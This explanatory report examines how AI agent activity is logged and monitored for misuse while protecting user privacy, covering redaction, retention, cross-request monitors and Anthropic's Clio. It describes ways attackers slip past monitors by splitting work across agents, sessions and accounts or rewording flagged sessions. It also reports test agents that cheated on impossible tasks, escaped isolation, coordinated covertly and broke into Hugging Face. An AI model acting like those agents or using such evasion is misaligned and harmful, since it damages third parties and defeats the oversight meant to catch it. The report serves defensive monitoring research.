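# Detecting harmful AI agent activity without exposing user data

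## What does monitoring an AI agent record, and what does it reveal about the user?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or another program. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it finishes the task. The companies that run agents keep records of this loop, known collectively as behavioural telemetry, which cover requests, tool calls, timings and errors.

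Companies want records of agent activity partly to fix faults and partly to catch harm. But a log detailed enough to reveal harm usually also contains the user's private material, because the agent was working on that material. Researchers and companies have tried several solutions. Some use software to summarize usage, or publish only statistics with noise added. Others monitor an agent's actions and ignore its text, scan conversations automatically without letting staff read them, or use encryption to pool warnings between companies. How well these methods can work depends on what the log contains.

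### One task, line by line

Suppose the office manager of a small clinic types to an AI agent, "Match September's invoices to the bank statement and e-mail the patients who still owe us money." The agent is part of a bookkeeping product, whose maker rents the language model from an AI company. The log below is invented but realistic.

| Time | Log entry | What a monitor learns | What a snooper learns |
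|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02:11 | Prompt from the manager's account, 96 characters, with its text | The purpose, against which to judge the later steps | The clinic is chasing debts |
| 18:02:16 | File read: `invoices_sept.csv`, 212 rows | The file fits the task | Patients' names, treatments and prices; from the row count alone, the size of the practice |
| 18:02:41 | Call to the bank, with a credential that permits reading and paying; 198 payments returned | The agent holds a power to pay that the task does not need | The clinic's bank and its income |
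| 18:03:05 | Command: run a matching script, 9 seconds | The agent ran some code | Very little |
| 18:03:18 | Agent's plan: "Hale disputes the charge; check that the test took place" | A reason for the next step | Hale is quarrelling with the clinic |
| 18:03:20 | File read: `hale_hiv_test.pdf` | A medical file in a bookkeeping job, odd without the line above | Hale took an HIV test |
| 18:04:02 | 14 e-mails sent, with addresses and text | Whether every recipient has an unpaid invoice | Who owes the clinic money, and for what |
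| 18:04:10 | End of task: 119 seconds, no errors | An ordinary length | Somebody works after six |

In the lines about Hale, a monitor that can't see the agent's plan sees only a bookkeeping agent opening a medical file, and should probably raise an alarm. The plan makes the step look reasonable, but whoever uses it to check the step also learns about a patient's HIV test.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts the information in agent logs into five kinds: the context of the run (which agents took part, and in what state), the inputs and results of each operation, runtime metadata such as times and costs, the agent's stated reasoning, and the permissions behind each action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a prompt entry that contains a timestamp, a sequence number, the prompt's length and the prompt itself. If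 an agent hands part of the job to a second agent, Anthropic's tracing software places the second agent's steps under the first's, so that the whole chain appears as one record. How much text is logged depends on the settings. According to Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, every event from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Cowork, its office agent, includes the user's e-mail address. Elastic also reports that Claude Code leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default, while Cowork includes full detail.

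That choice of settings follows the distinction between content and metadata. Content is the text of prompts, responses and files. Metadata is everything a log holds about that text, such as time, length, account and tool used. The two can overlap. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns health-care customers that protected health information may appear in file names and metadata attached to a message. The file name `hale_hiv_test.pdf` is an example. Tool arguments, the details an agent sends with a call, look technical but often contain the user's own words.

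Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured which parts of an agent's tool-call records reveal information about the user. They invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, had agents carry out four tasks for every user, and asked other language models to guess the attributes from the tool-call records, without the conversations. The models got 17.97% right with no record and 26.25% with the record of one task. With only the metadata and the order of the calls, they got 14.53%, less than with no record. Adding the arguments raised the figure to 27.71%.

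In this test, the leak came from content in tool calls. The leak was modest, and the users were synthetic. The models recovered only 35 of 16,000 exact identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers. They did better on traits, correctly naming the user's religious belief in about half of cases, though blind guessing would have got some of those right too.

### Misuse and overreach

A monitor looks for two kinds of harm, and they leave different evidence.

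A person may use an agent to do harm. A thief with the office manager's password could have the agent collect every patient's bank details, or the manager could have it invent invoices to send to an insurer. The agent may have permission for each step even though the purpose is wrong. That purpose is visible mostly in content, or in a pattern across many steps.

An agent may also exceed what its user authorised. The clinic's agent might settle the dispute with Hale by paying a refund, which its credential happens to allow. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more than its current request needs. To catch this, a monitor has to compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. This often takes less private material than one might think. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues,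 2026) gives the case of an agent that handles the wrong customer's records. The monitor has to know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not who that customer is.

A user whose agent has overreached is the victim and will normally be glad to hand over the log, but a user who is misusing an agent has good reason to withhold it.

The agent's own log can miss both harms because, as *AgentSpy* (2026) points out, it records the agent's steps but not what the programs it ran did. The line about the matching script, for example, does not show whether the script matched invoices or copied them to a stranger's server. The paper's tool, also called AgentSpy, runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file) of every program the agent starts. This adds the missing information,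 but the resulting record is longer and reveals more about the user.

Two numbers describe how well such a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful tasks that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless tasks that it flags. If 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Staff who open every flagged log will then read users' private business in 999 harmless tasks to find the 90 harmful ones.

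### Private from whom?

Several parties may hold a piece of the clinic's log. The bookkeeping company that deploys the agent can keep all of it. The model provider receives whatever goes into the model. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. If the bookkeeping company reaches the model through a cloud company, the cloud company may process the data instead of the model provider, as Anthropic says of its models on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. The services that the agent contacts, here the bank and the e-mail host, keep what they receive under their own policies.

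An intermediary platform should learn more about a user than any single shop does, because it handles more of the agent's calls. The experiment by Duan and colleagues fits this expectation. Models given only the calls to one service guessed 24.24% of attributes correctly, while models given all the calls in four linked tasks guessed 32.77%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of records.

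A promise from one holder of the data also does not bind the others. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent researched a telephone across eight publishers' sites and attached a privacy request to every call. Publishers that honoured the request stopped logging. The model provider's log stayed basically unchanged, and still included which publishers the agent had called, in what order and with what questions.

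Whether a log is private therefore depends on whom it is meant to be private from. The clinic might be concerned about the provider's staff, the provider's software, other companies, or readers of a report the provider publishes about how people use its agents. Many people would let a program scan their invoices for fraud but would object to an employee reading them. Yet Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products and found only 6 that let users opt out of human review.

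### Four protections

Companies offer four protections under the general heading of privacy, and readers of their policies easily take one for another.

One approach is to collect less data, usually called data minimisation. Lahjouji and Colaco give the rule as gathering, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a common standard for software logs, recommends recording the model's name and the amount of text, but leaving out the messages themselves unless somebody opts in. This keeps unrecorded data from leaking, but also prevents anyone from finding warning signs in it.

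Another is to delete soon. The strictest version on general offer is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's policy both define it in roughly those terms. The provider's computers still handle the full text while they work on the request, and the promise has exceptions that matter for agents in particular:

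- Anthropic's hosted agents fall outside ZDR, because their session transcripts persist until the customer deletes them.
- Data that an agent passes to outside tools and websites falls outside it too.
- Several of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.1 among them, require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise.
- If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.
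- Even with no flag, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious.

A provider can also restrict who may read the log, which engineers call access control. In one arrangement, for example, OpenAI keeps customers' content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. This may satisfy a clinic that worries about curious employees at the provider, but it offers less protection against a court order or a break-in because the text is still stored.

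The remaining protection limits what can be learned from the counts, charts and summaries that leave the system. Aggregation means publishing or examining only totals or summaries over many accounts. "Agents reconciled invoices for 3,000 clinics in September" reveals almost nothing about any one clinic, though a similar count for a town with only one clinic would reveal a good deal. Differential privacy is stricter. It mathematically guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely if one person's data were different. Neither method changes the raw log, which the provider may still store in full.

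### Why removing names is not enough

One simple way to prepare an agent's log for sharing is to remove the names and keep everything else. Xu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, in three kinds of work that included reconciling customers' totals. They planted faults in 210 of 240 runs and prepared each log for sharing in 15 different ways. For each version, they checked whether a diagnostic program could still find and repair the fault, and whether an attacker with a list of 32 possible customers could pick out the right one.

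Ordinary redaction failed both to hide customers' identities and to preserve evidence of the agent's errors. The redaction software searched for patterns such as e-mail addresses and telephone numbers and blanked them out. The attacker still singled out the customer in 225 of 240 runs, because identifiers survived in encoded or unusual forms, such as an e-mail address inside a notification. A cruder search had found only 49 such runs, so a company that used it to check its redaction would have greatly overestimated the protection. In 60 of the runs, the agent had used or mixed in the wrong customer's records. The diagnostic program detected all 60 from the unredacted logs but none from the redacted ones, because redaction had removed the evidence.

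Two other methods did much better. In one, trusted software made the comparison before sharing the log and reported only the outcome, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer". In the other, the software replaced each identifier with a pseudonym, using the same pseudonym for it throughout a run. With either method, the diagnostic program repaired every fault, and the attacker's search for identifiers found nobody. A second, independently written program repaired all 42 faults with the pseudonyms and 39 with the comparisons. The attacker's failure to find anyone should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same forms of identifier that the attacker looked for.

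The numbers left in the logs could still identify a customer. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could do so in 97 of 240 runs, whichever of the 15 methods the researchers had used. In the clinic's log, the entry "212 rows" is metadata that would mean nothing to a stranger, but the clinic's accountant or billing company would recognise it at once. Deleting seven such counters from the version with comparisons stopped this attack without reducing the number of repairs the original diagnostic program made. That is encouraging, but it worked because the researchers knew which attack to expect.

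Another difficulty with pseudonyms is deciding how long they should last. When Xu and colleagues kept the same pseudonyms across all the runs, an attacker could tell without error which logs shared a customer and a set of input data. With fresh pseudonyms for every run, the attacker did no better than chance on the reconciliation work, but still did very well on one of the other two kinds of work. If a clinic's pseudonym changes with every task, a monitor cannot see that the account that matched invoices on Monday copied the whole patient list on Tuesday. A lasting pseudonym lets the monitor link the two tasks, but it also lets anyone else who gets the log do the same.

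## Why is checking each request on its own not enough?

Per-request screening judges each request on its own and keeps nothing afterwards, so it doesn't need lasting pseudonyms. A request is one call to the language model, and an agent makes many of them in a single task. A classifier reads the request, and often the model's reply, and scores how harmful it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or raises an alert. Otherwise the provider can delete the text at once.

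The program doesn't need any history or the user's identity, so it fits well with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI confirms that its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually. This kind of screening also works well against blunt misuse, such as an outright request for help robbing a bank, because the request itself contains all the evidence the classifier needs.

Checking each request on its own can miss harm that someone spreads over several sessions, accounts or agents, because no single request contains all of it. A request may include more than one step, since the model keeps no memory between calls and agent software usually sends the earlier steps of a session along with each new one. But a new session starts with an empty record, and so does a second agent that receives only part of the job.

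A harmful scheme can be made up of requests that are each harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a scheme in which people used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. A classifier strict enough to block their cover letters would also block nearly everyone else's.

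### Two espionage campaigns and a runaway test

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, which is a real profession.

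Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, though it doesn't explain how its systems measured this. The investigators then concluded from the speed and volume of requests that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second, faster than any person could work. A check on one request can't measure that speed, because doing so requires comparing the timing of several requests.

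A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described an operation against roughly 50 organisations by a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007. A lead agent divided up the work and sent it to many subagents at once. Meanwhile, other agents searched security products for flaws or collected documents on a schedule. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session could continue the campaign. A monitor that checked each request on its own would not have had this record of the whole operation.

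Anthropic banned the accounts, but its write-up doesn't explain what first drew attention to them. The case is good evidence that attackers spread their work over agents and sessions, but without that detail it offers little guidance on how to catch them.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved far more agents. It began in an internal test at OpenAI, not in customer traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safety classifiers switched off. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for anything that might help them pass.

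OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to study. These were so long that its investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

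The incident report from OpenAI shows how many chances the company had to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the internal network. Staff trace this to ExploitGym and find an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks the shared service offline. OpenAI discovers that agents had gained administrator control of it. |
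| 7 July | After repairs, the cyber tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detects unusual calls to the systems that control identities and permissions. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and the match connects the two investigations. |

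The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the last step, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked and learned that the two incidents were the same. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier record as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

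None of this proves that per-request screening would have failed, since OpenAI had turned it off. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the test activity as unsafe, and that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is making these claims about its own products in hindsight, but they are plausible because the agents discussed their cheating quite openly.

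The June alert shows a different problem. It was correct, and the staff who followed it up found the message board. But an agent probing a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. The best sign that something larger was under way was the communication between agents, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise its significance.

### How weak evidence adds up

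Linking requests can help a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. Harmless requests average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A careful attacker's requests average only 0.3, with the same spread. Assume the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and are independent, so knowing the random part of one score doesn't help predict the random part of another.

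The provider will accept a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which puts the threshold at 3.72. A harmful request must then score 3.42 above its own average to trigger the alarm. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so the classifier is nearly useless against this attacker.

Now let the monitor add up the scores of *n* requests from the same attacker. The expected total is 0.3*n*. The spread of the total grows more slowly, to √*n*, because some of the random highs and lows cancel out. Measured in standard deviations, the attacker's total therefore lies 0.3*n*/√*n*, or 0.3√*n*, above that of a harmless user. With the false alarm rate still at 1 in 10,000, now for each set of *n* requests, the detection rate is

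Φ(0.3√*n* − 3.72),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*.

| Harmful requests linked | Shift of the total, in standard deviations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 2.12 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 24% |
| 200 | 4.24 | 70% |
| 400 | 6.00 | 99% |

Checking 200 requests separately gives the provider 200 chances to catch the attacker, but also 200 chances to accuse a harmless user. To keep the false alarm rate at 1 in 10,000 for the whole set, the provider would have to raise the threshold for each request to 4.89, which would leave about a 0.04% chance of catching the attacker even once. Linking the same requests raises the detection rate to 70%, with the same classifier and the same false alarm rate.

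All of that gain comes from knowing that the 200 requests belong to one actor. Linking them also reduces privacy, because the provider needs an account number, pseudonym or other identifier that lasts as long as the pattern does. If the attacker splits the requests evenly across ten accounts that the monitor can't connect, the monitor has only about an 8% chance of flagging at least one of them.

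These results look better than real ones would because they assume each user's scores are independent of one another. A nurse may ask about overdoses all week for a good reason, so her scores will all tend to be high instead of averaging out. If the scores of each user's requests, harmful or harmless, have a correlation of 0.05, linking 200 requests catches about 0.7% of attackers instead of 70%, and no number of requests would raise the detection rate above 1%. A provider could recover some of the loss by comparing the nurse with other nurses or with her own past behaviour, but it would have to know more about her.

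Adding scores also fails if the individual requests contain no evidence of harm. If two hundred cover letters each look ordinary, their combined score won't look suspicious either. To find the job fraud, a monitor would have to compare the letters' contents and notice that one person was applying under several names.

### Tests of monitors that look across requests

Brown and colleagues tested both the attack and a defence. They wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer and weak models mostly get wrong. They then had a weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts, send these to a stronger model and assemble the answers. On 50 biology questions, asking GPT-5 directly produced the right answer 1.3% of the time, while the best version of the splitting method produced it 50.6% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of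 the right answers were lucky, but the difference is still large.

As a first defence, they used Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, to judge one prompt at a time. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the split-up questions. The weak classifier in the worked example above is therefore fairly realistic, since its shift of 0.3 standard deviations is equivalent to an AUC of 0.58. Training Llama Guard on samples of the attack raised its score to 0.76.

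Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of single prompts. From each user's history of 10 to 400 prompts, their monitor selected up to 30 that the trained classifier had scored as most suspicious, and a model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A model that reasons poorly about a user's history seems to gain little from it.

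Attackers can respond by hiding harmful requests among harmless ones. This tactic defeated a simpler monitor that kept only the most recent prompts, and it caused many more false alarms in the monitor that kept the most suspicious ones. Even an AUC of 0.86 would be too low for a large provider. If the scores of harmful and harmless users were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with that AUC would catch only about 1.4% of harmful users at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

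In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three monitors on 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless histories. Half of the harmless histories contained material that resembled an attack. One monitor judged each session separately, another read the whole history, and the third read the 50 messages ranked as most telling. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

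Azarafrooz also made a harder version of the attacks. A second model reworded the sessions that the single-session monitor had flagged, trying up to six times to get each one past it.

| What the monitor read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on suspicious-looking harmless histories, of 14 | False alarms on plainly harmless histories, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
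| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| The whole history | 23 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 | 0 |

The drop from 26 to 14 is unsurprising, because the rewording specifically targeted the single-session monitor. The whole-history monitor's failure to do better is more surprising, because every history was short enough for the model to read in full. It missed six reworded attacks that the single-session monitor caught, apparently because it gave little weight to a few bad sessions among many that looked authorised. It also caught five that the single-session monitor missed, so the two are partly complementary.

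Choosing what to read appears to matter more than reading everything. But the advantage of the 50-message monitor over the single-session one rests on five attacks, in a test that used untuned prompts and one family of models. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, warns against using the results for fine rankings or as estimates for real traffic. The false alarm rates are also very high. Three false alarms in 14 histories is about 2,000 times the rate in the worked example, although these histories were deliberately difficult.

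### What the monitor has to keep

The most successful monitor in each experiment read a few dozen messages rather than a full history. Keeping only those messages is better for privacy than keeping everything, but they are the ones that look worst out of context, and might include a patient's question about overdoses or a lawyer's notes on a client accused of fraud.

A monitor that kept a running total of suspicion scores would reveal much less, because it could delete the text and store only each account's total and number of requests. But it would miss harm that is visible only when someone reads the requests together, and anyone investigating an alert would have just a number to work from.

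Either design has to keep some information from one request to the next, which strict deletion prevents. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. It is testing a system that automatically scans related requests without letting staff read them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for some of its models.

The monitor must also link the right requests. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to that user, but an account doesn't always identify who is using it. Anthropic reports that one hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. A monitor that links requests by key would attribute the attack to those owners, and their ordinary requests would make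 the attack harder to detect.

A provider could link accounts in other ways, such as by payment details, devices or network addresses. This would catch some attackers who use several accounts, but it would also link people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a monitor that links accounts by network address would treat the clinic's office manager and everyone else on the clinic's network as one actor.

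## Can AI models summarise usage so that no person reads it?

A monitor can also link accounts by what their users ask for. If forty accounts make the same unusual request in the same week, they may well belong to one operator, even if they share no payment details or network addresses. But noticing this requires reading everybody's conversations. Anthropic has its own language models do much of that reading and write summaries, which staff read instead of the conversations.

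Anthropic's best-documented system of this kind is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". It turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics, so that analysts don't have to read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One entry on the map is "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures".

### From conversation to cluster

Suppose the clinic's office manager had typed the request about September's invoices into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from a personal account. Clio would handle it like this:

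1. It extracts attributes from the conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code counts simple things, such as the number of turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions, such as what the user wants. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places, telephone numbers and all other proper nouns. The result might be "The user asked for help matching invoices to bank payments and e-mailing patients with unpaid bills."
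2. Another model converts that sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a request to "chase late payers" ends up close to the clinic's even though the wording differs.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because an abuser who knew it could work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.
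4. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a short description and a name, perhaps "Reconcile accounts and request overdue payments", again with instructions to leave out anything private.
6. The same model rates the name and description for privacy. A 1 means that the text could single out a person, a 3 that it might narrow the field to a few thousand people, and a 5 that it has no identifying details at all. Clio removes clusters that fail this check.

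Finally, Clio groups the clusters into broader categories for browsing. The paper estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that rate, a run on a million would cost less than $500.

The main study used a million conversations from one week in October 2024, of which just over 10% were about web and mobile app development, the largest category. All the published results come from Anthropic's free and Pro consumer accounts, so they would not have included the clinic's real bookkeeping product, which uses the model through Anthropic's API.

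### Anthropic's own tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on topics they had chosen in advance. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it sorted 84% correctly into 18 categories. The test itself probably caused some of that drop, since Claude wrote the worrying conversations evasively and some of the categories overlapped.

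Even so, Clio seems to be least accurate on the material that matters most for safety. Neither figure is a detection rate, because a system can correctly file a conversation under "drugs" without showing whether the user is selling them or writing a novel about them.

Anthropic's staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some of the requests. That's a concern for agents, whose sessions are often long and varied, although the incomplete summaries usually kept the more harmful requests.

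A model rated privacy on the five-point scale at three stages of a run on 5,000 real conversations. It gave about 10% of the raw conversations a 1 or a 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. After the first round of summaries, that share fell to about 1.5%. None of the finished cluster descriptions scored 3 or below.

Finding no failures is more reassuring when more clusters are checked. With no failures among 50 clusters, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, compared with about 1% for 250 clusters.

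A more basic problem is that a prompted model does both the final privacy check and the audit of the results, using the same scale. If it can't recognise some kind of leak, the leak will get through and the audit won't count it. The model classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created the private ones by inserting invented names, addresses and similar details into descriptions. The scale also measures only whether a text identifies someone. In the model's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts is an example of a 5, because it doesn't say who the user is.

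### When Anthropic looks up the accounts

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to take part in sexual role-play. Clio compares meanings, so it grouped some requests that a search for repeated text would have missed.

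Anthropic has to identify an account to remove it, so it runs Clio differently for safety work. These runs keep clusters of any size and skip the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see the results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic says it doesn't take automatic action against accounts because of a cluster alone.

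Anthropic uses Clio's safety runs for enforcement rather than aggregate reporting, and can trace their clusters back to individual users. Privacy in these runs therefore depends on access control, and the audit of finished cluster descriptions provides little evidence about it. Anthropic has a good reason to treat safety runs differently, since a minimum of, say, 50 accounts per cluster would hide a criminal group that used only five. But somebody who hears that Clio is "privacy-preserving" could easily assume that nobody can trace a cluster back to them.

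Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers, a task that doesn't require identifying users. A model gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible classifier mistakes.

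The classifiers wrongly flagged many people who wanted help with job applications, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. However, they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

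The comparison assumes the model's concern score is correct, so some of these disagreements could be the model's mistakes. Its scores followed human judgement fairly closely on a sample of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This kind of comparison may be the best use of Clio for safety, because the provider can fix a classifier for everyone after reading only descriptions of clusters.

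Clio is much less useful against a lone offender because it finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not suited to finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio also excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, even from safety runs, so it can't find anything there.

### Summaries of one user's activity

Anthropic built a different system for individual users. In October 2024 it had released "computer use", which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier can't distinguish the two from a single click.

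*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method for summarising usage. A model first summarises each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. The original can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long and may include screenshots. The summary describes in a few hundred tokens what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.

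A single request to a model can then hold hundreds of these summaries, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern, usually one user's. The report describes the kinds of use and any possible harm, assigns a level of harm, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report. If they agree that something looks wrong, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

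In the clinic's case, the summary of one task might be "Matched invoices to payments, opened a patient's test result to check a disputed charge, and e-mailed 14 patients." If the model left out the disputed charge, the reviewer wouldn't know why the agent opened the test result. Summaries can also omit details that connect one task to another, such as the different names on a fraudster's cover letters.

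Anthropic's staff checked the summaries of individual interactions and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. They had the impression that the reports on whole users were highly reliable, but gave no detection rate or false alarm rate for them.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might well have missed them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues report was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That was early in the technology's life, so it is weak evidence of what people do with agents now.

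Hierarchical summarisation protects privacy mainly by reducing how much people read. It isn't designed to make the summaries anonymous, and Anthropic applies the same access controls to them as to the original text.

| | Clio for usage research | Clio for safety | Hierarchical summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one summary covers | Similar conversations from many accounts | Similar conversations from any number of accounts | Usually one user's activity |
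| Main protection | Minimum cluster size and a final privacy check | Access limited to a few authorised staff | The same access limits as for the original text |
| Can its readers trace it to an account? | Ordinary analysts can't | Yes | Yes |
| Who reads it | Analysts, and sometimes the public | Authorised safety staff | Anthropic's Safeguards team |

In all three cases, the original conversations still exist, and some employees can open them for limited purposes. Users have to trust Anthropic to keep everyone else out, unless the summarising runs inside hardware designed so that the operator cannot see the data.

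### Secrets planted in the data

Published summaries create a separate risk because they can reveal private information to people who never had access to the conversations. One test is to plant canaries, which are invented secrets that prove a leak if they appear in the output.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing canaries, such as fake e-mail addresses, telephone numbers or street addresses. A simple program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained at least one canary. It then described each cluster by quoting representative conversations.

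Canaries, or planted secrets, leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters (96%). But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries appeared (2.8%), because each description quoted only a few people.

Mehta then added two defences, a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and pattern-matching redaction software. No canaries leaked with both in place, although the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test the defences separately, but the redaction probably prevented most of the leaks, because the 32 remaining clusters still contained 1,699 canaries, about 93% of the original number, and the program was still quoting from them. The software's list of patterns included some written to match the canaries, so it's not surprising that it caught them all.

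The results are a good reason not to quote users in published summaries. They don't show that Clio leaks, since Clio writes new descriptions from summaries that should already omit identifying details. The test also counts only exact copies. A summary that mentioned "a bookkeeper whose clinic is in dispute with a patient over an HIV test" would pass, although Hale and the clinic might both recognise it.

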